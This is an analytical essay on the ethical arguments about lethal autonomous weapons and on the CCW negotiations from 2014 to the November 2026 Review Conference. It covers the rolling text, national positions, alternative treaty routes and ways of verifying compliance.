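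Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that distinction, proportionality and military necessity already imply a duty to have a person judge each use of lethal force. If he is right, better software could not satisfy that duty. But Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a commander could arguably fulfil them by judging carefully before launch. Asaro wants a new treaty to make the duty of human judgement explicit.

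### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks whom we should put on trial if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. In this scenario, the aircraft did not malfunction and nobody ordered the attack.

Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine itself could be held responsible for a death caused by an autonomous weapon. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and they can't control what it learns later. The commander sent it into battle but didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow compares the case to that of child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to take full responsibility. He argues that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, and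 that using these weapons would be unethical because no one could.

One reply is that the commander should answer for the risk, as with artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, but his objection concerns machines that act on something like their own beliefs and desires. A Russian V2U drone with a fixed recognition model does not do this. In 2016 he conceded that his argument had been controversial and probably depended on a richer idea of autonomy than many planned weapons would satisfy. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and argues that it rests on an incoherent assumption. If a machine doesn't really make decisions, people make all the decisions involved in its use.

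Other philosophers accept that someone must be responsible and suggest who. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, suggests people in the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a sufficiently senior person accepts the blame in advance. This ensures that somebody answers for a wrongful attack, and an officer who might go to prison would have a strong reason to ask for better tests. The arrangement is less clearly fair if the officer could not have foreseen the failure.

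Autonomous weapons also create a practical gap in accountability, whatever one believes about machine minds. Asaro notes that criminal liability often requires proof of a guilty state of mind. Suppose a drone kills a family because a developer used too few pictures of local cars, a tester missed the problem and a commander trusted the test. Each was careless, but perhaps none of them committed a war crime. The state would still be answerable to the victims. Human approval of targets doesn't reliably close this gap. People reportedly approved the school in Minab as a target, and the Pentagon hasn't published who was at fault.

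The practical gap is a good reason to name a responsible officer before launch, keep records and investigate mistakes. It justifies a ban only on weapons so unpredictable that no officer could reasonably take responsibility for them.

### Dignity

According to the dignity argument, people are entitled to have another person consider whether they should die, and a machine can't do this. On this view, letting a machine choose whom to kill wrongs even a lawful target, and would do so even if the machine never made a mistake. Human Rights Watch argues that algorithms reduce people to data points and that machines can't respect the value of a life. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) records that Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, called the use of unmanned systems for force in policing an "affront to human dignity".

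Sparrow develops the idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person and not merely as an obstacle. Sparrow argues that when a machine picks the target, nobody relates to the victim as a person.

But we accept other weapons whose users don't know whom they will kill. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away doesn't know who is there, and mines kill whoever steps on them. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, argues that the moral difference between autonomous and accepted weapons is illusory. Firing a shell blindly into a trench doesn't seem to show a soldier more respect than using a drone that first checks for a uniform.

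Sparrow largely grants this point and relies on convention instead. We rightly condemn mutilating a corpse, even though it causes no pain, because it expresses contempt. He thinks most people see killing by robot the same way, as treating human beings like vermin, and he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to the idea. This is a real argument, but it depends on attitudes that may change, for example if people learned that the alternative was heavier shelling. Sparrow admits the case is much weaker than campaigners would like, but he still thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty.

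*Crimes of dispassion* adds that autonomous weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, because official authorisation and routine weaken moral restraint. One way to test this would be to compare how often crews abort attacks with and without autonomous modes, but armies don't publish those figures.

### Armed groups and easier wars

Campaigners also worry about who will have these weapons in ten years. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* predicts that they will spread to armed groups and criminal organisations. The argument is that the weapons will be cheap, states' technology will leak or be copied, and groups with few trained people will gain the most.

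The war in Ukraine bears out much of this, because guidance modules are already cheap and both armies copy captured equipment. A small group would probably gain a lot from drones that don't each need a pilot.

A treaty would have little direct effect on a group that ignores the law and buys open-source software and hobby parts. It could still stop states from manufacturing finished weapons by the hundred thousand, some of which would end up on the black market. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines is an encouraging precedent, because the number of victims fell greatly afterwards even though several military powers never joined. But a mine is easier to identify than a piece of code, and recognition software can also have civilian uses.

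Asaro argues that leaders will go to war more readily if they risk fewer of their own soldiers, and that automated weapons might start or escalate a conflict that no leader wanted. He compares the second risk with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading worsened a fall of about 9 per cent in the Dow Jones share index. Sparrow agrees that robotic weapons make war more likely but points out that piloted drones do too. The argument about risking fewer soldiers therefore applies to remote warfare in general. The danger of accidental escalation is more specific to autonomy, and it supports strict limits on weapons that could fire across a tense border without an order.

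### Whether machines could spare more civilians

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, uses humanitarian concerns to argue for autonomous weapons rather than against them. He argues that soldiers often break the laws of war and that robots could be made to break them less often, which would mean fewer dead civilians, so governments should pursue the technology. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he expects robots to do better than human soldiers, though not perfectly.

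He gives six reasons to expect it. A robot:

- can hold its fire when unsure, because it needn't protect itself;
- could carry better sensors;
- feels no anger or fear;
- needn't ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations;
- can combine information faster;
- could report crimes by the soldiers around it.

His evidence on human conduct includes a US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, and 17 per cent thought all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

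These figures are disturbing, but they don't show that an autonomous drone would kill fewer civilians. "Mistreated" meant needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone, which a flying drone wouldn't do anyway. Arkin also compares robots mainly with frightened soldiers on the ground. A drone pilot in a bunker is in much less danger and can also wait, so part of the benefit comes from removing people from the battlefield, not from automating the choice of target. Arkin lists distinguishing combatants from civilians among the problems still unsolved.

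Arkin argues that robots can wait before firing, but cheap one-way drones may give armies the opposite incentive. A drone that doesn't attack before its battery runs out is lost anyway, so an army that judges its software by the number of hits will be tempted to lower the threshold for attacking.

Sparrow also objects on moral grounds that a soldier who carelessly killed two civilians could not defend himself by saying that others usually kill three. On this view, Arkin's argument works only if the number of deaths is all that matters. This is a fair point about blame, but a government choosing between two weapons should surely care a great deal about the number of deaths. If good tests showed that an autonomous weapon halved civilian deaths, anyone who wanted to ban it would need a very strong reason. The ICRC doubts that such evidence will emerge, because promoters of new weapons often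 promise more humane wars, yet today's most technologically advanced conflicts have caused widespread devastation.

Arkin's argument is a reason not to permanently ban every autonomous weapon, but it doesn't justify using one before anybody has shown that it is safer than a piloted alternative.

### The cost of self-restraint

Even governments that accept some of these objections fear being the only ones to act on them. Human approval takes time and needs a radio link that the enemy can jam. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that as soon as one country could do without human oversight, all the others would have a powerful incentive to follow. O'Connell writes in *Banning Autonomous Weapons* that people who reason this way want to reinterpret any legal or moral rule that slows them down. She contrasts them with people who think that security depends first on respect for law.

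The fear has some basis. The ICRC attributes the survival of anti-personnel mines partly to the reluctance of military powers to give them up before their rivals do. But a state's duty to spare civilians doesn't lapse when its enemy breaks the rules, so the argument can apply only to limits that go beyond existing law.

Such limits might also restrict armies less than people assume. The ICRC doesn't count a drone as autonomous merely because it locks onto a target that a person has already chosen, so its proposals would still allow terminal guidance. An army would give up drones that search unsupervised for soldiers, or for vehicles among civilians. Those drones might become very valuable, and a country losing a war would find it hard to do without them. If both sides accepted the same limits, neither would lose much relative to the other. But each would need some way to know that the other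 was complying, even though a software change can turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one.

### Meaningful human control

Governments could regulate these weapons without defining autonomy precisely by requiring "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36, named after the rule on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase into the debate in 2013. Human Rights Watch later devoted a report to it, according to Reason's article *Killer Robots*, which calls a ban premature.

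The word "meaningful" excludes token control, such as a person pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Article 36 listed the main conditions for meaningful control in a 2016 paper. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users need accurate information about the weapon, the intended result and the place of use. They must be able to exercise judgment and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. Experiments on supervisors suggest that these conditions are hard to meet in practice.

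Critics reply that each condition needs a number or a limit, which the phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't set. It leaves open how much reliability is enough and whether "in time" means before launch or before impact. American officials prefer the term "human judgment", partly because a commander may fulfil an intention better with a precise weapon that nobody can steer. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argued in 2015 that bomber crews in the Second World War had little control over where their bombs fell, so a definition that demands far more control than soldiers have usually had won't show what is new about autonomous weapons.

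The phrase is easy to support because it is vague. Britain uses it while leaving its commanders wide discretion, and campaigners use it to argue for a ban. But the conditions do have substance, as three cases show.

| | Anti-radar weapon | Interceptor protecting a city | Drone hunting soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users predict what it will attack? | Yes, if they know which radars are in the area | Yes, if the airspace is closed to other aircraft | Only roughly |
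| Could the target become protected? | Seldom | Almost never | Yes, within seconds |
| Main danger to civilians | People near the radar | Falling debris, or an airliner | Mistaken identity |
| Does it work without live supervision? | For a short search | Within fixed limits | No |

An anti-radar weapon such as the Harpy could meet most of the conditions without a radio link. Its users have less control the longer it flies, because the enemy can move a mobile radar next to a block of flats. Keeping the search short and fitting a mechanism that disables the weapon afterwards would remove much of that danger.

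A person who has three seconds to approve each of the interceptor's shots adds little control. People exercise control earlier, when they set the height and speed of permitted targets and decide where wreckage may fall. Ukraine's skies have been closed to civilian flights since 2022, so a fast object on a Shahed's usual route is very unlikely to be an airliner. With the same settings near a working airport, the interceptor could hit an airliner.

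A Russian commander has come close to claiming that drone software recognises uniforms perfectly. Even perfect recognition would not be enough for a drone that hunts soldiers, because a uniform doesn't show whether a soldier is unconscious or trying to surrender. The ICRC warns that using such drones in large numbers could amount to an attack that leaves no survivors, which the law forbids. A live operator with a clear picture and enough time could restore human control, but the weapon would then be a piloted drone aided by software.

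### Which arguments justify a ban

| Argument | What it justifies, if sound | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Software can't apply the law | Limits on targets and places, and for now a ban on hunting people | Much better software |
| Nobody is fairly responsible | A ban on unpredictable weapons, and records for the rest | A commander who can foresee the risks and accepts them |
| Killing by algorithm violates dignity | A permanent ban on weapons that select people | A change in what people consider respectful |
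| The weapons will spread and make war easier | Limits on production and export, or a wide ban if states can enforce it | Evidence that armed groups would get them anyway |
| Machines could spare civilians | No ban on weapons that prove safer | Tests that find no benefit over piloted drones |
| Restraint helps less careful states | No costly one-sided limits | A treaty that rivals keep |

These arguments support banning every autonomous weapon only if states could enforce a wide ban or if, as Asaro argues, a person must judge each use of lethal force. The ICRC proposes a narrower ban, on weapons whose effects users can't predict and weapons that target people. It would allow the rest to strike only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, with limits on time, area and number of strikes.

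Landmine law offers a precedent for treating people and objects differently. States restricted landmines in 1980 and 1996, and when that failed to protect civilians, most of them agreed in 1997 to ban mines that a person sets off, but left anti-vehicle mines legal. This distinction has always been somewhat awkward because vehicles carry people. A drone that attacks a tank may kill its crew of three as surely as one that targets them outside it, and if killing by algorithm violates their dignity, it should do so in either case.

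The better reason for the distinction is that a tank is much harder to confuse with something civilian, and its status changes less often than a person's. This doesn't apply to every object. A rule that banned only the targeting of people would still let a drone search a road for vans, putting the families inside them at risk. Restricting targets to tanks, radars and other plainly military equipment therefore matters as much as the ban.

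## The international negotiations on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They have agreed on a description of such a weapon and a list of principles for using one, but not on whether any of it should become law. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write an "instrument", which could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines.

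### How one country can block the rest

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties. The convention is mainly a framework. Its bans and limits are in five protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each country decides which protocols to accept. A sixth protocol could cover autonomous weapons.

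CCW meetings decide by consensus, so a single party can block a sentence that 127 countries support. The rule also applies to procedure. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia threw the November conference into disarray on its first day by blocking the agenda. A year earlier, the parties' annual meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

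The consensus rule keeps Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel in the negotiations, and a protocol they all accepted would cover many of the countries that build autonomous weapons. But the rule also lets a government that wants no treaty weaken the text for years and then block it at the end.

### The talks up to 2025

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They met informally from 2014 and set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, one of which is that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

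States then proposed different next steps. In 2023, 14 states, most of them Latin American, submitted a complete draft of a sixth protocol, which is listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. A year later, Australia, Canada, Japan and others offered draft articles based on existing humanitarian law, while Pakistan proposed elements of a new legal instrument. The group's mandate from 2023 left the choice between these approaches open, requiring the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

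The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another in December 2024 by 166 to 3. The United States voted for both. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a third by 156 to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against. None of these resolutions limited any weapon. The second set up consultations in New York. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the Geneva group, said there that agreeing a binding treaty went "beyond our present mandate".

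The United States had meanwhile started its own initiative, the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which covers all military AI, from logistics to weapons. It calls for legal reviews, testing, training about automation bias and a way to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. It is nonbinding and nobody checks whether the endorsing states follow it, so it mostly records what those states say they already do.

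### The rolling text

In den Bosch introduced a draft in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks, so diplomats called it the rolling text. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon could still meet this definition if the target's parameters were set in advance. A drone set to attack any military truck on a certain road would therefore count, while one that can only follow a truck its pilot has marked probably wouldn't.

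The draft followed what diplomats call a two-tier approach, banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. It banned the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that nobody could use lawfully. It also banned using a weapon where people could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Most of these bans restated existing law.

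The restrictions were more specific. States "should" do the following:

- keep each weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission;
- make sure it can be deactivated in time, or that it disables itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

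Taken literally, the last restriction would stop autonomous weapons from targeting soldiers, because soldiers aren't objects. But it was only a recommendation, and the draft had no explicit ban on weapons that target people. Campaigners and some governments asked for one at a consultation in January 2026, as Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. Participants also complained that the draft recommended testing and legal reviews instead of requiring them, and that it let states keep forbidden weapons for training and developing countermeasures. That exception came from the cluster-munition treaty, but In den Bosch left out the treaty's reporting duties.

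### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The draft's central phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which it said was needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. The phrase is related to "meaningful human control", with "context-appropriate" added to allow for differences between, for example, a missile-defence gun and a drone searching a valley.

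Pakistan gave the clearest account of "judgment" and "control" in September 2025, according to the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (2026). Judgment means answering the legal questions of whether the target is lawful, whether civilian harm would be excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control is the power to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. For example, a commander who sends a drone to search for armoured vehicles exercises judgment by working out how many cars use the nearby road. The commander exercises control by limiting the drone to ten minutes and a small area, and by being able to recall it.

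The phrase left open how much of this can happen before launch. In den Bosch asked governments whether people could exercise judgment and control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces his questions). If so, a drone without a radio might comply, provided that its users had set tight enough limits. Otherwise, the phrase would rule out most of the weapons that armies want for jammed areas.

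The United States objected to the word "control" altogether and, at the March 2026 session, proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). An officer could exercise such judgement and care and still launch a weapon that nobody can steer or stop, whereas a duty of control would also set requirements for the weapon. American diplomats have some reason to say that existing law doesn't use the phrase "human control". Pakistan replied that states should ask whether the safeguards address this century's problems, not whether the words are already in the law.

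### From the December draft to the September report

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and adopted its report by consensus on the final evening. The report left out several clauses from the earlier drafts. Hankyoreh 21 compared it with the June 2026 draft, but most of what the magazine found missing had also been in the December draft.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report | What an instrument with the new wording could allow |
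|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable effects | Forbids use if people can't anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Clause deleted | Using a poorly understood weapon after a reasonable effort to estimate the harm |
| Weapons that nobody can use lawfully | States must not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer them, with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Clause deleted | Building and exporting them, though using them would stay illegal |
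| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" | Counting software's own limits as "control" |
| Number of attacks | One of the limits that states should set | Limit deleted | Any number of attacks from one launch |
| Changes to the mission | No significant change without a person | Reportedly deleted | A drone that finds no radars and switches to vehicles |
| Modified weapons | States should review changes that significantly affect targeting | Clause deleted | Retraining a recognition model without another legal review |

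The deletions matter because the people drafting the next text will probably start from this report. The report isn't law, so deleting a clause from it doesn't legalise anything, including indiscriminate attacks.

Removing the clause on unpredictable effects caused the most surprise. Israel argued that the law requires attackers to reasonably assess the expected harm from the information they have, not to foresee what a weapon will do. The United States said that the clause duplicated another one, which already required states to follow international law. These objections are hard to reconcile, because the clause can't both repeat existing law and demand more than it does. Austria said that the clause had long been in the text and no one had questioned it.

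Reversing the order of "judgement and control" may change the meaning. "Human" described both nouns in the old order, but in the new one it clearly describes only judgement. Supporters of the old wording, including Portugal and Pakistan, feared that this would allow a machine to exercise control. A government could then argue that a drone's software exercises control by keeping the drone inside a programmed boundary. Such a boundary is useful, and people usually set it, but nobody could call off an attack inside it.

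The limit on the number of attacks matters mainly for swarms, since a single one-way drone can attack only once. If one command launches 50 drones whose shared software picks the wrong target a tenth of the time, an average of five attacks will be mistakes. If a person had to authorise each group of five drones after the first, they would have nine chances to notice a problem and stop the remaining attacks.

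The rule about changing missions addresses behaviour that CSIS attributed to Russia's V2U drones at Velykyi Burluk, where they reportedly left a planned mission to attack a crowd. The rule may not have disappeared completely, because Turkey was still stating for the record how it understood a paragraph about "mission parameters" hours before the report's adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the meeting.

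Under another safeguard in an early version of the rolling text, states were to ensure that a weapon's effects were "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to its users. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticised the December draft for leaving this out. The June draft restored it, and the September report dropped it again. Russia, India and Israel said terms such as "explainable" and "traceable" were unclear, so a representative of the University of Nottingham supplied definitions the next day. Turkey objected that nobody can expect absolute predictability from a system that learns, and Pakistan answered that it wasn't asking for that.

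At least one passage apparently became stronger. The December draft said that states "should" carry out legal reviews, and Turkey's statement indicates that the later text changed this to "must". Turkey added that it understood "must" to reflect only each state's existing obligations. Turkey is not a party to the treaty that requires such reviews.

### The new definition

The September report also changed the description of an autonomous weapon. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the weapons and components now only have to be "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage targets "in a way that results in loss of life", without intervention by a human operator.

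Before the group adopted the definition, In den Bosch read out an interpretation that classifies systems by what they can do rather than what their makers designed them for. On that reading, the definition covers an interceptor built to select and destroy Shaheds by itself if it could also kill someone. It also covers a drone with an autonomous mode even if its crew always selects the targets, much as the Pentagon's approval rules do.

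He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation the attackers have identified. If the attackers choose only a category and the software decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon is still autonomous. This distinction is very close to the one in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and leaves the same doubt about a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive.

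Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, thinks that "operating together" could cover far more than the older wording. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, a distant computer may identify it and any of several weapons may attack it, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. On Sari's reading, states might have to carry out a weapons review of a sensor merely because its data could reach an autonomous weapon. His reading seems closer to the words than that of In den Bosch, who said that the new wording meant the same as the old. It also has the advantage of covering targeting software that runs far from any drone, but it could make the definition too broad to apply.

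### Where governments stand

In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that supported negotiating on the basis of the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The number passed 70 in March 2026, when a group of African states joined. In August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 66 CCW parties among these states, just over half of the convention's 128 parties.

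| Government | Position in 2026 | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | A binding CCW protocol | Existing law wasn't written for automated targeting |
| Pakistan | New safeguards, including human control | Weapons must be predictable enough to control |
| United States | Voluntary norms | Rejects "human control" as a requirement |
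| Russia | No new bans or restrictions | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its form of control |
| Turkey | No binding treaty | The law doesn't require constant direct control |
| China | More rules, developed within the CCW | Every party must accept the mandate |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate within the CCW | Keep the consensus reached in September |

In a September speech recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". Austria told the same meeting that another mandate to deliberate would solve nothing. It said the September report fell well below its expectations and blamed a few delegations for making fundamental changes at the last minute.

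Even so, most supporters of a treaty decided to use the report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the report didn't reflect all the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Using it was sensible, since rejecting it would have left the November conference with no agreed text.

### The Review Conference

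The CCW's parties hold a Review Conference about every five years, where they can launch negotiations on a new protocol. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* listed 98 supporters by the conference's midpoint. The legal news site Jurist describes them more cautiously as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states would have supported a one-year deadline.

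Løvold, who covered the conference, recorded how the proposal changed.

| Time | What the proposal said |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
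| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate" an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The United States wanted voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow hadn't authorized "negotiations" of any kind. The treaty's supporters dropped the protocol to win over both countries. Russia then rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and got its way on both.

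The parties agreed that the expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Any party can block the text during those two years or its adoption as a protocol afterwards.

The loss of "negotiate" probably matters less than the loss of "protocol". In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding treaty. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas the CCW's expert group doesn't know what kind of instrument it is writing, so every dispute about wording can turn into a dispute about whether the text will bind anyone. The verb isn't new to the group either, since the previous Review Conference told it in 2021 to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Since then the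 task has progressed slowly from possible measures to elements of an instrument and now to an instrument.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. He told AFP that the next stage should be to work out which weapons the law forbids and which it only regulates, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said it set out no clear path to a binding instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

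The campaigners' reading fits the agreed text better than Thöni's. He is right that the parties have never before promised to write an instrument by a set date. But the deleted words "prohibitions and restrictions" would have required the sorting of weapons that he hopes for. The mandate allows a treaty but gives the states that oppose one no reason to change their minds by 2028.

### Other routes to a treaty

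Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. They could go to the General Assembly or negotiate among themselves, as other states did with mines and cluster munitions.

| Route | Who can stop it | Who would probably be bound | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Any party | Possibly the main military powers, if they agree | Blinding lasers, 1995 |
| General Assembly | Enough states to defeat a vote | Most supporters, and perhaps some doubters | Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 |
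| Treaty among willing states | Only the participants | States that already want strict rules | Mines, 1997; cluster munitions, 2008 |

The blinding-laser protocol is the best argument for keeping the negotiations in the CCW. States banned those weapons by consensus before any army had used them widely. However, few armies thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas Russia and the United States are investing heavily in autonomous drones.

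Negotiations on autonomous weapons might move outside the CCW, as those on mines and cluster munitions did. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but didn't ban them. That October Canada invited other governments to write a ban outside the CCW, and they signed one 14 months later. On cluster munitions, the CCW's Review Conference of November 2006 couldn't agree to negotiate a treaty, so Norway started separate talks, and the participants adopted a ban in May 2008. When the United States and others tried to pass a weaker CCW protocol in 2011, about 50 states objected, mostly because it would have legitimised weapons they had banned. The CCW's consensus rule, which can prevent a strict treaty, let these states protect one by blocking the weaker protocol.

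Both bans were negotiated quickly because countries that disagreed could stay away, as the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be missing the same countries. It would still bind manufacturers in the countries that joined, and it might make other armies more reluctant to use the weapons openly. But it would be unlikely to restrain either side during the war in Ukraine.

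Countries may leave a weapons treaty when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the danger from Russia, and all five have since left. Autonomous drones could be more useful to them than mines. They would probably refuse to join a treaty that banned all such drones, or would later leave it, but they might stay in one that banned only weapons that search for and attack people.

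The General Assembly offers a middle course. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. States could do the same with whatever draft on autonomous weapons exists in 2028, though the treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. The 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted are just over half of the UN's 193 members, but the Assembly's earlier resolutions won more votes than that, so a moderate text might gain wider support.

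An agreement can directly limit what Russia and the United States do only if they join it, and the CCW is the most likely place to reach one they would join. A treaty among willing states is a much more promising way to set a clear standard soon. Supporters can work in the CCW until 2028 while preparing a text elsewhere, which would also give opponents a reason to compromise.

### Checking compliance

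Inspectors can recognise a landmine by looking at it, but they may not be able to see whether a drone is autonomous, because that may depend on a single setting. A crew could show them software that waits for a pilot's command, then load a version that attacks by itself later the same day.

The September definition makes this harder because it depends on what a weapon is capable of. A drone that recognises trucks and steers itself into a marked one already has nearly everything it needs to choose a truck itself. If "capable" includes what the drone could do after a small update, most guided drones are autonomous weapons. If it covers only what the present software can do, a state can quickly change a drone's legal status by updating that software. A treaty would have to specify which meaning applies before anyone could check compliance.

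Inspectors could feed a drone recorded video, give it no operator commands and see whether it begins an attack. This test would reveal an autonomous mode unless that mode stays locked until someone enters a code.

Inspectors could also check that drones in service carry approved software. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. A state could give inspectors the hash of each approved version without revealing the software. If 5 per cent of a large stockpile carried other software, checking 59 drones at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the check would not show what the approved software does, and if the software were retrained often, inspectors would constantly need new hashes.

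Records of attacks would be more useful, because a violation happens when someone uses the weapon. The control station could log the software version, the permitted area, any target a person marked and when the radio link failed. If the state deposited a hash of each day's log with a neutral body, investigators could tell whether it had changed the log after a disputed strike. The state could still falsify the log before depositing the hash, or refuse to hand the log over. The station would also receive no data from a drone without a radio after launch, so the log would have to include the limits the crew had set.

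The University of Nottingham's representative used "traceable" to mean that a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour are recorded and preserved so that people can reconstruct them. The September report dropped the word, and with it the most obvious starting point for verification. Turkey said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which suggests that the word will be difficult to restore.

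Wreckage can provide some evidence without the state's cooperation, as it did with the V2Us that had no modem. If a drone had no radio, carried software trained to recognise people and struck a moving person, the attack was very probably autonomous. A rule against such drones would therefore be easier to check than a general duty of human control, although a state could hide the software with encryption or fit a radio that it never used.

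The mine and cluster-munition treaties work without a permanent inspectorate. Their members report on their stockpiles and can question one another, and independent researchers publish evidence of violations. Similar arrangements might be enough for a treaty that mainly aims to protect civilians, but they would not reassure commanders who fear that a rival will switch on a hidden autonomous mode when war starts. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably survive some cheating, because an army that gave them up could still fight with guided drones. A ban on all autonomous drones would need much better verification than anyone has yet proposed in Geneva.
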